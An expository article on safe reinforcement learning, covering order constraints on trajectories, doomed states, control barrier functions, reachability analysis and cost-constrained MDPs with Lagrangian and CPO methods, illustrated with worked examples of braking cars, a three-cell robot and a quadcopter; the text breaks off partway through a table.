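# Safety in reinforcement learning: bad states, cost limits and rules about whole trajectories

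## Reinforcement learning and the question of what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. In each situation, the agent picks an action, receives a number that scores the result, and then faces the next situation. Nobody tells it which action was right, but over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Engineers have used the method for robots, board games, traffic signals and communication networks.

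Learning by trial and error is a problem when errors do serious damage. A helicopter learning to hover, for example, may crash and be unable to try again. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem, and most of the research defines safety as avoiding bad situations or spending little time in them. Some requirements do not fit this definition. For example, a courier robot may have to collect a parcel before it goes to the customer's door. Both places are harmless, but visiting them in the wrong order breaks the requirement.

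### The basic model

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state when an action is taken in the current state. In the grid world of Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, a robot that tries to move right may do so with probability 0.8 and slip up or down with probability 0.1 each.

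The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. Whether it holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Bista gives the example of a robot that observes only its current camera image. The robot can have different velocities when it sees identical images, so the same action can lead to different places. Adding the velocity to the state fixes this problem.

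A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Most authors mean a memoryless policy, which uses only the current state and returns either one action or a probability for each action. When only reward matters, this restriction doesn't reduce the reward the agent can achieve. Bista notes that, under standard assumptions, an MDP that runs indefinitely with discounted rewards has an optimal policy that is memoryless and always takes the same action in the same state.

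An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. An episode is a trajectory that ends, either after a fixed number of steps or when the agent reaches a final state. Some tasks, such as cooling a data centre, have no natural end.

To compare trajectories, the agent needs a single score for each. This is the discounted return,

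r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts; near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Since chance may play a part in what happens, the agent maximises the expected return, the average over all trajectories that its policy can produce.

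Rules about what a robot must do are inconvenient to write in terms of raw states, which may be cell numbers or long lists of sensor readings. The MDP in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) therefore includes a labelling function, which attaches to each state the facts that are true there, such as "this is region A". A trajectory then yields a sequence of labels, and a rule is true or false of that sequence.

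### Three cells in a row

A very small example is enough to show the difficulty. Three cells lie side by side:

A – S – B

The robot starts at S. At each step it may move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is, and its moves always succeed. The left cell is labelled A, the right cell is labelled B, and the middle cell has no label. The robot must visit A and then B.

That instruction is slightly ambiguous in ordinary English. On a lax reading, the trajectory S, B, S, A, S, B would pass, because the robot visits B after visiting A. The strict reading applies here, so a robot that enters B before visiting A has failed, whatever it does afterwards.

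If the robot has three moves, it can follow seventeen trajectories, and only S, A, S, B fulfils the mission. In eight of the others, the robot enters B too early. In the remaining eight, it never does anything wrong but runs out of time.

Suppose every step that ends in B earns a reward of 10 and every other step earns nothing, with γ = 0.9 and no time limit. A robot that goes right at once and stays there collects a discounted return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. A robot that visits A first reaches B two steps later and collects 81. An agent that maximises its return therefore goes straight to B and fails the mission.

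The designer cannot reward the robot for reaching B only after a visit to A, because the reward in an MDP depends on the state and the action (and perhaps the next state), and none of these records where the robot was earlier. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which takes its examples from driving, similarly points out that numerical penalties alone do not easily encode a requirement to reach a goal after a checkpoint.

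The policy has the same problem. At S the robot has to go left the first time and right the second, although the state is the same both times. If it always goes left it never reaches B, and if it always goes right it enters B first. A memoryless policy that picks a direction at random can get the order right only by luck. Hau and Abate note more generally that a policy for such a task may have to rely on past states or actions.

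This does not violate the Markov assumption, because the current cell and the chosen move predict the next cell perfectly. The cell does not record whether the robot has already been to A, but the robot's movements do not depend on that. A state can therefore contain everything needed to predict the next state without containing enough to check whether the robot has followed a rule.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

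García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare several definitions, call this one the most generic, and build their own on it.

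García and Fernández's definition is generic because it leaves open what a safety constraint is. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call safety a "heavily overloaded" term. Some authors use it for consistent performance, some for keeping within constraints, some for giving the agent the right objective, and some for making sure that a human can intervene. The three-cell problem falls under constraints, and García and Fernández's definition allows for it because it doesn't require a constraint to be about single states.

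The definition also leaves open when the constraint must hold. If training takes place in a simulator, violations during training may do no harm, and it is enough that the finished policy behaves well. A physical robot that learns while operating must also behave safely during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) divides existing methods into those that arrive at a safe policy by the end of learning and those that enforce safety throughout.

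Safety during learning is by far the harder of the two. García and Fernández explain that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can recognise the state as undesirable, and that it cannot return from some of these states. They conclude that in high-risk settings an agent cannot avoid these visits completely without some outside knowledge. The same problem arises when safety depends on the order of visits. A robot that chooses its moves at random will go right from S half the time. It may eventually learn to go left first if each failure carries a heavy penalty and it can tell whether it has been to A, but by then it will have failed repeatedly.

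A constraint's content does not determine when it must hold. A ban on certain states or a rule about the order of events may apply from the first episode or only after training.

### Good states, bad states and the order of visits

Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, observed that safety is mainly a matter of visiting good states and avoiding bad ones, both in methods that limit the expected sum of costs and in methods that keep a system inside a safe region. Their counterexample, of which the three cells are the smallest version, is a robot that must visit region A and then region B. Neither region need be safe or unsafe in itself, but visiting B before A may mean that the mission has failed.

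Aksaray and colleagues acknowledge that some constraints are easy to impose by deleting the unsafe states from the model and letting the agent learn on the rest. This does not work in the three-cell example, because the robot needs both A and B to complete its mission and S to start. If the designer deletes nothing, every trajectory in which the robot enters B too early is still available.

Their formal problem is as follows. The agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. It has a rule φ with a built-in deadline, which fixes the length of an episode, and a required probability p, which must be less than 1. It has to find a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, subject to

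Pr(the labels in episode j satisfy φ) ≥ p, for every episode j = 0, 1, 2, …

The rule applies from the first episode, before the agent has learned anything. It is a constraint, separate from the reward. In the paper's example, a drone must complete a pick-up and delivery in each episode, and it earns its reward by flying over areas worth monitoring. A designer who lowers p accepts more failed deliveries to get more monitoring. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the constraint under certain assumptions about how the drone moves.

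With the deadline, the right action depends on the agent's cell, whether it has been to A, and the time remaining. Aksaray and colleagues point out that an agent which has not yet visited A may explore freely at the start of an episode, but must head for A when time is short. In the three-cell example, a robot at S can wait if it has ten moves left, but not if it has three.

Household examples suggest that the order of actions can matter for preventing accidents, not just mission failures. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents that run on language models, includes the hazard of opening a pressure cooker before releasing the pressure. It classifies this as a dangerous order of actions, separate from forbidden states.

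Someone who prefers to define safety by states can reasonably reply that the danger is a state: the cooker is open while still under pressure. Once the model includes the pressure, the rule about order becomes a ban on that state. This works because releasing the pressure physically changes the cooker. A visit to A leaves no such trace, so in the three-cell model a robot in B has the same state whether it visited A first or went directly to B. The disagreement is therefore about what one may add to the state and what drawbacks the additions have.

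The 2021 diagnosis still largely holds. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) names two main types of safety specification, one for costs that accumulate and one for the cost at each step, and neither covers the order of events. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) claims to go beyond most papers on safe reinforcement learning because it accepts arbitrary rules about time and sequence. That comparison favors the paper's own method, but the 2024 paper, written by researchers who work on state constraints, describes the field in the same way.

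### Two meanings of "trajectory-level"

A reader who searches this literature for constraints on whole trajectories will find two quite different things under the same name.

When some authors describe a constraint on a whole trajectory, they mean a limit on a quantity added up along it. *MDPO* (2026), a method for training dexterous robot hands, starts from a limit on the cost at each step, rewrites it as a limit on the sum of the increases in the highest cost so far, and calls the result the "trajectory-level" form. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise distinguish the cost of a whole trajectory from the cost of one state or action. García and Fernández describe constraints as a function of the "entire state trajectory", although several of the constraints they have in mind are bounds on the expected return or its variance.

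Other authors use "trajectory constraints" to mean requirements on the sequence of actions itself. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures, uses them to encode the order in which certain actions must happen for safety.

A trajectory can be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other. The trajectories S, A, S, B and S, B, S, A visit each cell the same number of times. If each cell has a fixed cost and there is no discounting, their total costs are equal, so any limit on the total allows both or neither. But the first trajectory fulfils the mission, while the second breaks the rule at its first move.

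From here on, we use "trajectory-level constraint" only in the second sense, to mean a requirement that is met or violated depending on the sequence of states, including their order or timing. An order rule is a trajectory-level constraint on the order in which the agent visits places. We call limits on sums "cumulative cost constraints".

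## Safety as staying out of bad states

A state constraint is appealing mainly because, unlike a trajectory-level constraint, it depends only on the current state. An engineer can specify the bad states before learning begins, such as a reactor above its pressure limit, a drone touching the ground or a car off the road. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, use the car as their example because the road is the set of safe states. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, report that studies of safety-critical robots widely define safety this way.

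Violations are also easy to detect. One reading of the sensors is enough to show that a robot has hit something, so a monitor needs no record of the past.

The definition also lends itself to proof. To show that a system never leaves a set of states, it is enough to show that from every state in the set, the next state is also in the set. The rest follows by induction, so a claim about infinitely many steps reduces to a check on single steps, for which control theory has well-developed methods.

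### Safe now and already doomed

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes safety by one or more functions g of the state. Each function defines a constraint, which state x satisfies when g(x) ≤ 0. The safe set contains the states that satisfy every constraint, and the unsafe set contains all the others. For a car at distance d from a wall, the single function g = −d is enough, and the car is safe as long as d is at least zero.

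Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which here is 40 metres. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, the car hits the wall two seconds later at 10 metres per second. The car's current state satisfies the constraint, so a monitor would report no violation, but no policy can prevent the crash. A doomed state is one that is safe now but from which no policy can guarantee safety.

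Hao and colleagues therefore define a second set. The feasible set of a policy contains the states from which an agent following that policy stays in the safe set at every future step, with probability 1. For example, a car 60 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second is in the feasible set of a policy that brakes hard at once, but not in that of a policy that holds its speed. The largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy succeeds, which in this example means the states with d ≥ v²/2b. Control theorists speak of a controlled invariant set. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) explains that from any state in such a set, some action keeps the trajectory inside indefinitely.

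The difference between the two sets matters for learning because a signal that comes only when the car hits the wall is too late. The agent made its mistake earlier, when the car was still well clear. Hao and colleagues train a function that estimates how much unsafety lies ahead under the current policy. The exact function is zero on the feasible set and positive everywhere else. The agent then changes its policy in a direction that both raises the reward and lowers this function.

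In an emergency braking test, the method stopped the car in time from all fifteen combinations of distance and speed, at a cost on average 1.05% above the best possible. Constrained policy optimisation, an established method that limits expected costs, also stopped the car in time, but at a cost 39.44% above the best. Three other methods each failed to stop it in time from at least one starting point. In four simulated navigation tasks with more complicated dynamics, the new method still violated a constraint in 0.3% to 4.9% of episodes. The learned function is an estimate, and the paper's guarantee of steady improvement assumes exact gradients, which a learner working from samples does not have.

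Curi and colleagues point out that if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as with Gaussian noise, then in general no policy can keep a system safe for ever. They instead require the system to stay safe with high probability over a fixed number of steps.

### Error states, backup policies and the way home

Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at these ideas in stages. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, start from a set Φ of error states. An episode ends when the agent enters one. The risk of a state x under a policy π is the probability of ever doing so:

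ρ(x) = Pr(some later state lies in Φ, starting from x and following π).

Geibel and Wysotzki's motivating case is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. They keep the risk of an explosion separate from the return, and maximise the return while holding the risk below a chosen limit. The obvious alternative is to give the explosion a large negative reward. They object that the return measures the plant's yield, and that it seems wrong to put an explosion on the same scale when people may die. With a penalty, the designer also doesn't know how likely an explosion is.

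Risk in this sense already covers doomed states, since their risk is high under every policy. But an agent that learns the risk by trial and error has to enter error states. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted an agent that could explore an industrial plant without ever damaging it. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy is guaranteed to avoid a fatal transition from there. A state is critical if at least one action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state, but the agent can still escape. All other states are safe.

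A simplified gas turbine, used as a test problem, shows that a state can earn a high reward even when failure is unavoidable. Reward rises with the fuel level, but above half of full fuel, a damaging vibration called humming grows at every step. The controller can change the fuel level by only 0.05 per step. At fuel level 0.95 and humming level 4, the reward is about 3.0, more than twice the optimal policy's average of 1.17, so an agent that judged safety by current reward would rate this state among the best in the problem. But from there, every possible pair of actions leads to a fatal transition within two steps.

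Hans and colleagues therefore give the agent two aids. A safety function estimates the worst reward that will follow an action, and a backup policy returns the system to known states when the agent reaches one it doesn't know. The agent starts in a safe state and gradually extends the explored area. In two simulated experiments, it covered large parts of the state space without a fatal transition, and the resulting data were good enough to learn the optimal policy. The agent had outside help before it began, since one backup policy was a simple existing controller and the other came from a teacher's demonstration.

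Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety by the ability to return. Most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final. A crashed helicopter breaks this assumption. So does a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift, although nothing bad happens to the skier on the way. Moldovan and Abbeel suppose that someone recalls the agent at a random time T. A policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy with which

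Pr(the agent gets from its state at time T back to its home state) ≥ δ.

The agent must also know which route leads back. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, two maps are equally likely, and the route home goes through a different state on each. The agent is unsafe even though a return route certainly exists, because it cannot tell which one to take. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Their own algorithm imposes a stricter condition that is easy to compute, so it is safe but may explore less than it could.

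An agent that explores safely must avoid bad states and also be able to return from the states it visits. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested both requirements on a simulated rover exploring Martian terrain beside a crater. A version that avoided danger but did not check for a way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only for a way back ruled out nothing, because every place was reachable in its model. The full method applied both requirements and explored more than 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach.

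Wachi and colleagues avoid the problem of doomed states by assuming that the agent has an emergency stop, which takes it from any state back to the start of the episode. This assumption is reasonable for a slow robot with a human supervisor, but a car 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second has no such action.

### Control barrier functions

Control theory offers a way to keep a system out of doomed states when the designer knows how it moves. The designer chooses a function h of the state and takes the safe set to be the states where h(x) ≥ 0. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) calls a system safe with respect to this set if the set is forward invariant, which means that every trajectory that starts inside stays inside. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state of the set, some available control input achieves

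dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h is large, the condition lets it fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) describes the boundary case in the same terms: at the edge of the safe set, the controller does not let the system leave.

The obvious choice for the car, h = d (the distance to the wall), fails because braking doesn't immediately change the rate v at which the distance shrinks. If the car reaches the wall while still moving, no brakes can satisfy the condition. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) concludes more generally that a designer must choose a safe set compatible with the system's dynamics. Limited brakes and delayed effects are common enough that the overview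 *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) has a section on each.

A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/2b.

If a is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). Full braking makes this zero, so a car inside the set can always satisfy the condition. With b = 5 and α(h) = 0.5h, the following limits apply to a car moving at 20 metres per second.

| Distance to wall | h | What the condition requires |
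|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | accelerate by no more than 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 | do not accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 | brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 | brake at 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | −10 | brake at 6.25 m/s², which the car cannot do |

The last row is the doomed state from before, and it lies outside the set.

*Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) restates a theorem that any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks from the permitted inputs keeps the system in the set, whatever its other goals. A learning agent can therefore propose any action, and a filter replaces those that aren't permitted with the nearest permitted one. For example, if the agent proposes to hold its speed at a distance of 60 metres, the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. The filter works from the first episode, so the agent never has to crash in order to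 learn.

The proof depends on the model being accurate. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. At 45 metres the designer's function still has a value of +5, but the car can no longer stop in time. Curi and colleagues also call the design of barrier functions challenging in general, and their own filter relies on a backup policy learned from an uncertain model.

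### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the boundary of the largest feasible set, so nobody has to guess a function h. It begins with a margin ℓ(x), which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the car, the margin is the distance d. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from x onwards if the controller does everything it can to keep that smallest margin large. In discrete time, with x′ as the state that follows x under action u,

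V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

The inner maximum is taken over actions, and the outer minimum keeps the lowest value of ℓ along the trajectory. A state with V ≥ 0 belongs to the largest feasible set. A state with ℓ ≥ 0 and V < 0 is doomed, meaning that it is safe now but will lead to a bad state whatever actions are taken. In continuous time, the relation between V and ℓ becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi differential equation.

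The braking model in Hao and colleagues' experiment is simple enough to solve by hand. In each step the car first covers the distance given by its current speed, and then its speed changes. With steps of one second and brakes of 5 m/s², the calculation starts from a car at rest:

- At rest, the car stays where it is, so V = d.
- At 5 m/s, it covers 5 metres and stops, so V = d − 5.
- At 10 m/s, it covers 10 metres and is then at 5 m/s, so V = d − 15.
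- At 15 m/s, V = d − 30.
- At 20 m/s, V = d − 50.

A car at 20 m/s therefore has V = 10 when it is 60 metres from the wall, and V = −20 when it is 30 metres away. The stopping distance is 50 metres instead of 40 because the car in this model keeps the speed it had at the start of each second until that second ends. With shorter steps, V approaches d − v²/2b, the barrier function from the previous example.

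Hans and colleagues' equation for learning a backup policy has the same structure but uses the reward of each transition instead of the margin. Hao and colleagues describe how researchers have since linked Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to reinforcement learning through discounted versions of the equation, which let an agent learn such values from data.

The classical computation stores V on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. The car has two variables, but a quadcopter described by fourteen would need 10¹⁴ grid points at only ten values per variable. A neural network can learn V without a grid, but only approximately, so a state with a small positive estimate may be doomed.

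### A quadcopter whose actions are all meant to be safe

In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) try to give the learner only safe actions, so that no filter is needed to correct its choices. Their agent flies a simulated quadcopter to a target position and holds it there. Each action is a list of fourteen gains rather than a thrust or torque. The gains determine how strongly an ordinary feedback controller reacts to errors in position, speed and so on. The researchers allow only gains that stabilise the craft, and they argue that any such choice keeps it within a prescribed safe set. If they are right, the agent can explore safely, even by choosing among these gains at random.

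They compared the trained policy with two versions that sometimes act at random and one that always does. Each policy flew forty simulated ten-second flights.

| Policy | Unsafe endings in 40 flights | Average total reward | Average changes of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0 | −1,873 | 27 |
| Random 10% of the time | 0 | −1,914 | 206 |
| Random 30% of the time | 0 | −2,143 | 515 |
| Always random | 0 | −2,353 | 987 |

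The largest pitch angle in any flight was about 18 degrees for the trained policy and 19 degrees for the random one. Learning made the flight smoother and more efficient but had almost no effect on how far the craft tilted. This supports the paper's main idea that the set of available controllers keeps the craft safe while learning improves its performance.

All the results come from a simulator, although the phrase "physical evaluation" appears in some captions, and they cover only one craft, with fixed mass, performing one kind of manoeuvre. Forty flights without a failure are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 7%. A real craft would also have sensor errors, delays and weak batteries, none of which the proof covers.

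The proof also has a gap. For each list of gains, it defines a separate measure of the craft's distance from its target and a safe region based on that measure, then shows that the craft stays in the region if the gains never change. But the agent changes them constantly, and a state inside one region may be outside the next. Switching between controllers that are stable on their own can make a system unstable. A common remedy is to make the agent hold each choice for a minimum time. The paper mentions such a minimum, but it can hardly have applied to the random policy, which made 987 changes in a flight of 1,000 time steps. The absence of failures under such rapid switching is encouraging, but it is an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem.

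### Deleting states

The simplest method is to delete the unsafe states from the model, along with every action that might lead to one. This requires no barrier function or differential equation, and it works with any learning algorithm. The reward stays the same, so the designer doesn't have to decide how large the penalty for a crash should be.

This is often enough for a slow robot on a floor plan. If the robot can stop within one step, it has no doomed states, so removing the walls and the top of the staircase removes all of the danger. Collisions and falls also suit the method because, unlike a visit to B in the three-cell example, they are equally bad however the robot got there.

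When the robot has momentum, one round of deletion is not enough. After the first round, there may be states where every action leads to a deleted state. The designer deletes these too, and repeats the process until nothing changes. In the one-second braking model, the first round removes the state in which the car is 10 metres from the wall at 15 metres per second, since its next position is behind the wall. The second round removes the state at 30 metres and 20 metres per second, because even braking, the car's best option, leads to the state just deleted. If 20 metres per second is the top speed, the process ends after four rounds, and the states that remain are those with V ≥ 0, the same set that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives.

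The procedure requires a model of each action's possible outcomes. Hashimoto and colleagues adapt it to unknown dynamics. They start with the whole safe region and repeatedly discard states from which the agent cannot be confident of staying inside for a given number of steps. They estimate the probability of staying inside cautiously from data. Their method needs a trusted initial set and known numerical features for describing states and actions. They warn that their guarantee applies only to a set fixed in advance. If the agent reuses the same data to search for the set and to update it during learning, they regard the method as a practical template that needs a separate certificate.

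Moldovan and Abbeel reject deletion as a general definition of safety. They give a small MDP in which two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other ends in an inescapable state with probability 1. Deleting the shared state would rule out the safe policy, but keeping it would allow the unsafe one. They explain that safety depends on how often the agent visits a state as well as on which states it visits. The argument is correct, but it assumes that the designer tolerates some risk, so that the agent may take a dangerous action once but not a hundred times. If the model is known and the designer tolerates no risk, a dangerous action is forbidden every time, and the number of visits no longer matters.

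Tolerating no risk can make the goal unreachable, however. The robot in Bista's grid world slips sideways in each direction with probability 0.1. In a corridor one cell wide with a drop on either side, it would have a 20% chance of falling at every step, so deletion would close the corridor even if it were the only way to the goal. A designer who needs the robot to cross has to state how much risk is acceptable, and the constraint then limits the probability of a fall instead of banning a set of states.

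## Safety as a limit on accumulated cost

A designer may also want to limit harms that are much smaller than a fall, such as the wear on a delivery robot's tyres or the times it sometimes passes too close to people. The total harm matters even though no single instance is a failure.

The standard model for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process, which Altman treated at length in a book of that name in 1999. It is an MDP with one or more additional functions, called costs, and a limit for each. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, let a cost function C assign a number to every transition, just as the reward does. The expected discounted cost of a policy π is

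J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …],

where C₀ is the cost of the first step, C₁ the cost of the second, and so on. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return J(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, d limits the expected number of unsafe steps, with later steps counting for less.

A limit on accumulated cost keeps reward and harm on separate scales, as Geibel and Wysotzki wanted for their chemical plant. The designer sets how much harm is acceptable, and the agent learns where to incur it. Gu and colleagues consider the cost of a whole trajectory the natural quantity in problems such as motion planning and resource allocation. They also warn that a limit of zero may leave the agent with very little reward.

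For example, a delivery robot might choose once per episode between a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and a slow route, with a reward of 6 and no cost. If the limit on the expected cost is 0.25, the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time, at random, and earns 7 on average. In an ordinary MDP, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, but here always taking the same route either exceeds the limit or earns only 6. The best policy is still memoryless, and Achiam and colleagues note that this holds for constrained MDPs in general, under mild technical conditions.

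No reward function makes this policy the only optimal one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that if two policies are optimal for some reward, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too. A reward that makes the quarter mix optimal therefore also makes always taking the fast route optimal. In this respect, a cost limit can express more than a reward.

### Putting a price on cost

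Altman showed that a constrained MDP with a known model becomes a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the idea. Instead of searching over policies, the designer searches over occupation measures. The occupation measure of a policy gives, for each state-action pair, the discounted number of times that the agent is expected to take that action in that state:

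ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of ρ(s, a) times the reward, and the expected cost is the same sum with the cost in place of the reward. Both are linear in ρ. Two policies with the same occupation measure ρ therefore have the same expected cost under every cost function.

When the model is unknown, most methods put a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, and the agent maximises the Lagrangian

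L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For the delivery robot, the fast route now gives a reward of 10 − λ and the slow route gives 6. If λ is below 4, the robot always takes the fast route and exceeds the limit, and if λ is above 4, it always takes the slow route and leaves its allowance unused. The correct value of λ is 4, which is also the rate at which the best average reward increases with the limit, so raising the limit by 0.1 raises that reward by 0.4.

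Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this approach to an identity. If reward r and cost c have the same discount factor, the value of r − λc is the value of r minus λ times the value of c. Any algorithm that learns from rewards can therefore use r − λc as its reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the dominant method in practice is PPO-Lagrangian, which uses this reward with PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy by following estimated gradients.

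The agent usually has to learn the price as well. In the primal-dual method, each improvement of the policy comes with an update

λ ← max{0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)},

where α is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it has allowance left.

The Lagrangian method has good theoretical support. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, with the best multipliers, the maximum of the Lagrangian equals the best return in the constrained problem, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from finding the multipliers.

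That conclusion needs some qualification. At a price of 4 the delivery robot earns the same whichever route it takes, so the price alone doesn't determine that it should take the fast route a quarter of the time. The 2019 theorem holds for a general class of policies, but only approximately for parametrised policies such as neural networks. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the agent must allow for a range of transition probabilities and the two values differ.

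### Staying near the limit during training

The primal-dual method is expected to produce an acceptable policy only at the end of training, because it adjusts the multiplier after violations have occurred. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead calculates a new multiplier at each update. Achiam and colleagues choose the new policy to maximise the estimated gain in reward while keeping its estimated cost within the limit and the policy close to the old one. It must stay close because the estimates rely on trajectories from the old policy, which provide little information about a very different one.

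The paper proves that the new policy's cost satisfies

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest permitted distance between the two policies, and ε measures how far the new policy's actions can change the expected cost in any one state, judged by the old policy's costs. The bound holds at every update, but it is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it permits an excess of about 1,400 times ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can collect more than 100 in total, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.07.

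In practice CPO also replaces the exact problem with linear and quadratic approximations, and it has a recovery step for policies that exceed the limit anyway. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This gives the agent some warning of the doomed states described earlier.

CPO was tested on simulated robots. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. In another, it had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all the tests. The primal-dual method usually reached an acceptable policy eventually, but when a four-legged robot learned to run, around the 350th update, the cost rose sharply because the penalty weight could not increase quickly enough. Starting with a very high penalty weight prevented violations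 in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

A fixed penalty did worse. For the four-legged robot, a penalty coefficient of 1 produced a policy that ignored the limit, while a coefficient of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward. The delivery robot's behavior changes in a similar way when its penalty coefficient crosses 4.

Wachi, Shen and Sui nevertheless list CPO among the methods without a safety guarantee. About half of the algorithms in their catalogue limit expected cumulative cost. Of those that learn by interacting with the environment, they list only DOPE as guaranteeing safety during training.

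Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have since proposed a method that controls violations throughout training. Each update stays as close as possible to the direction that improves the objective fastest, but the nearer the expected cost is to the limit, the more slowly it may rise. This condition is much like the one for control barrier functions, applied to the policy's parameters instead of the robot's position and speed. If the gradients are exact, a policy that starts within the limit stays there. When they are estimated from trial runs, the expected cost may exceed the limit, but with high probability the excess stays below a certain margin. More runs make the margin smaller but don't remove the part that comes from biased estimates. Mestres and colleagues used the method to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small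 drone in simulation, and both policies then worked on the real machines without further training. They acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the theory's assumptions.

### Seven ways to write the constraint

Expected cumulative cost is one of seven formulations that Wachi, Shen and Sui distinguish. In the table, h runs over the steps of an episode from 0 to H, c is a cost between 0 and 1, ξ is a limit, U is a set of unsafe states, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

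| | Formulation | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected cumulative cost | E[Σ γʰ c(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ ξ | The discounted total is within the limit on average |
| 2 | "State constraint" | E[Σ γʰ 1(sₕ ∈ U)] ≤ ξ | The discounted number of unsafe steps is within the limit on average |
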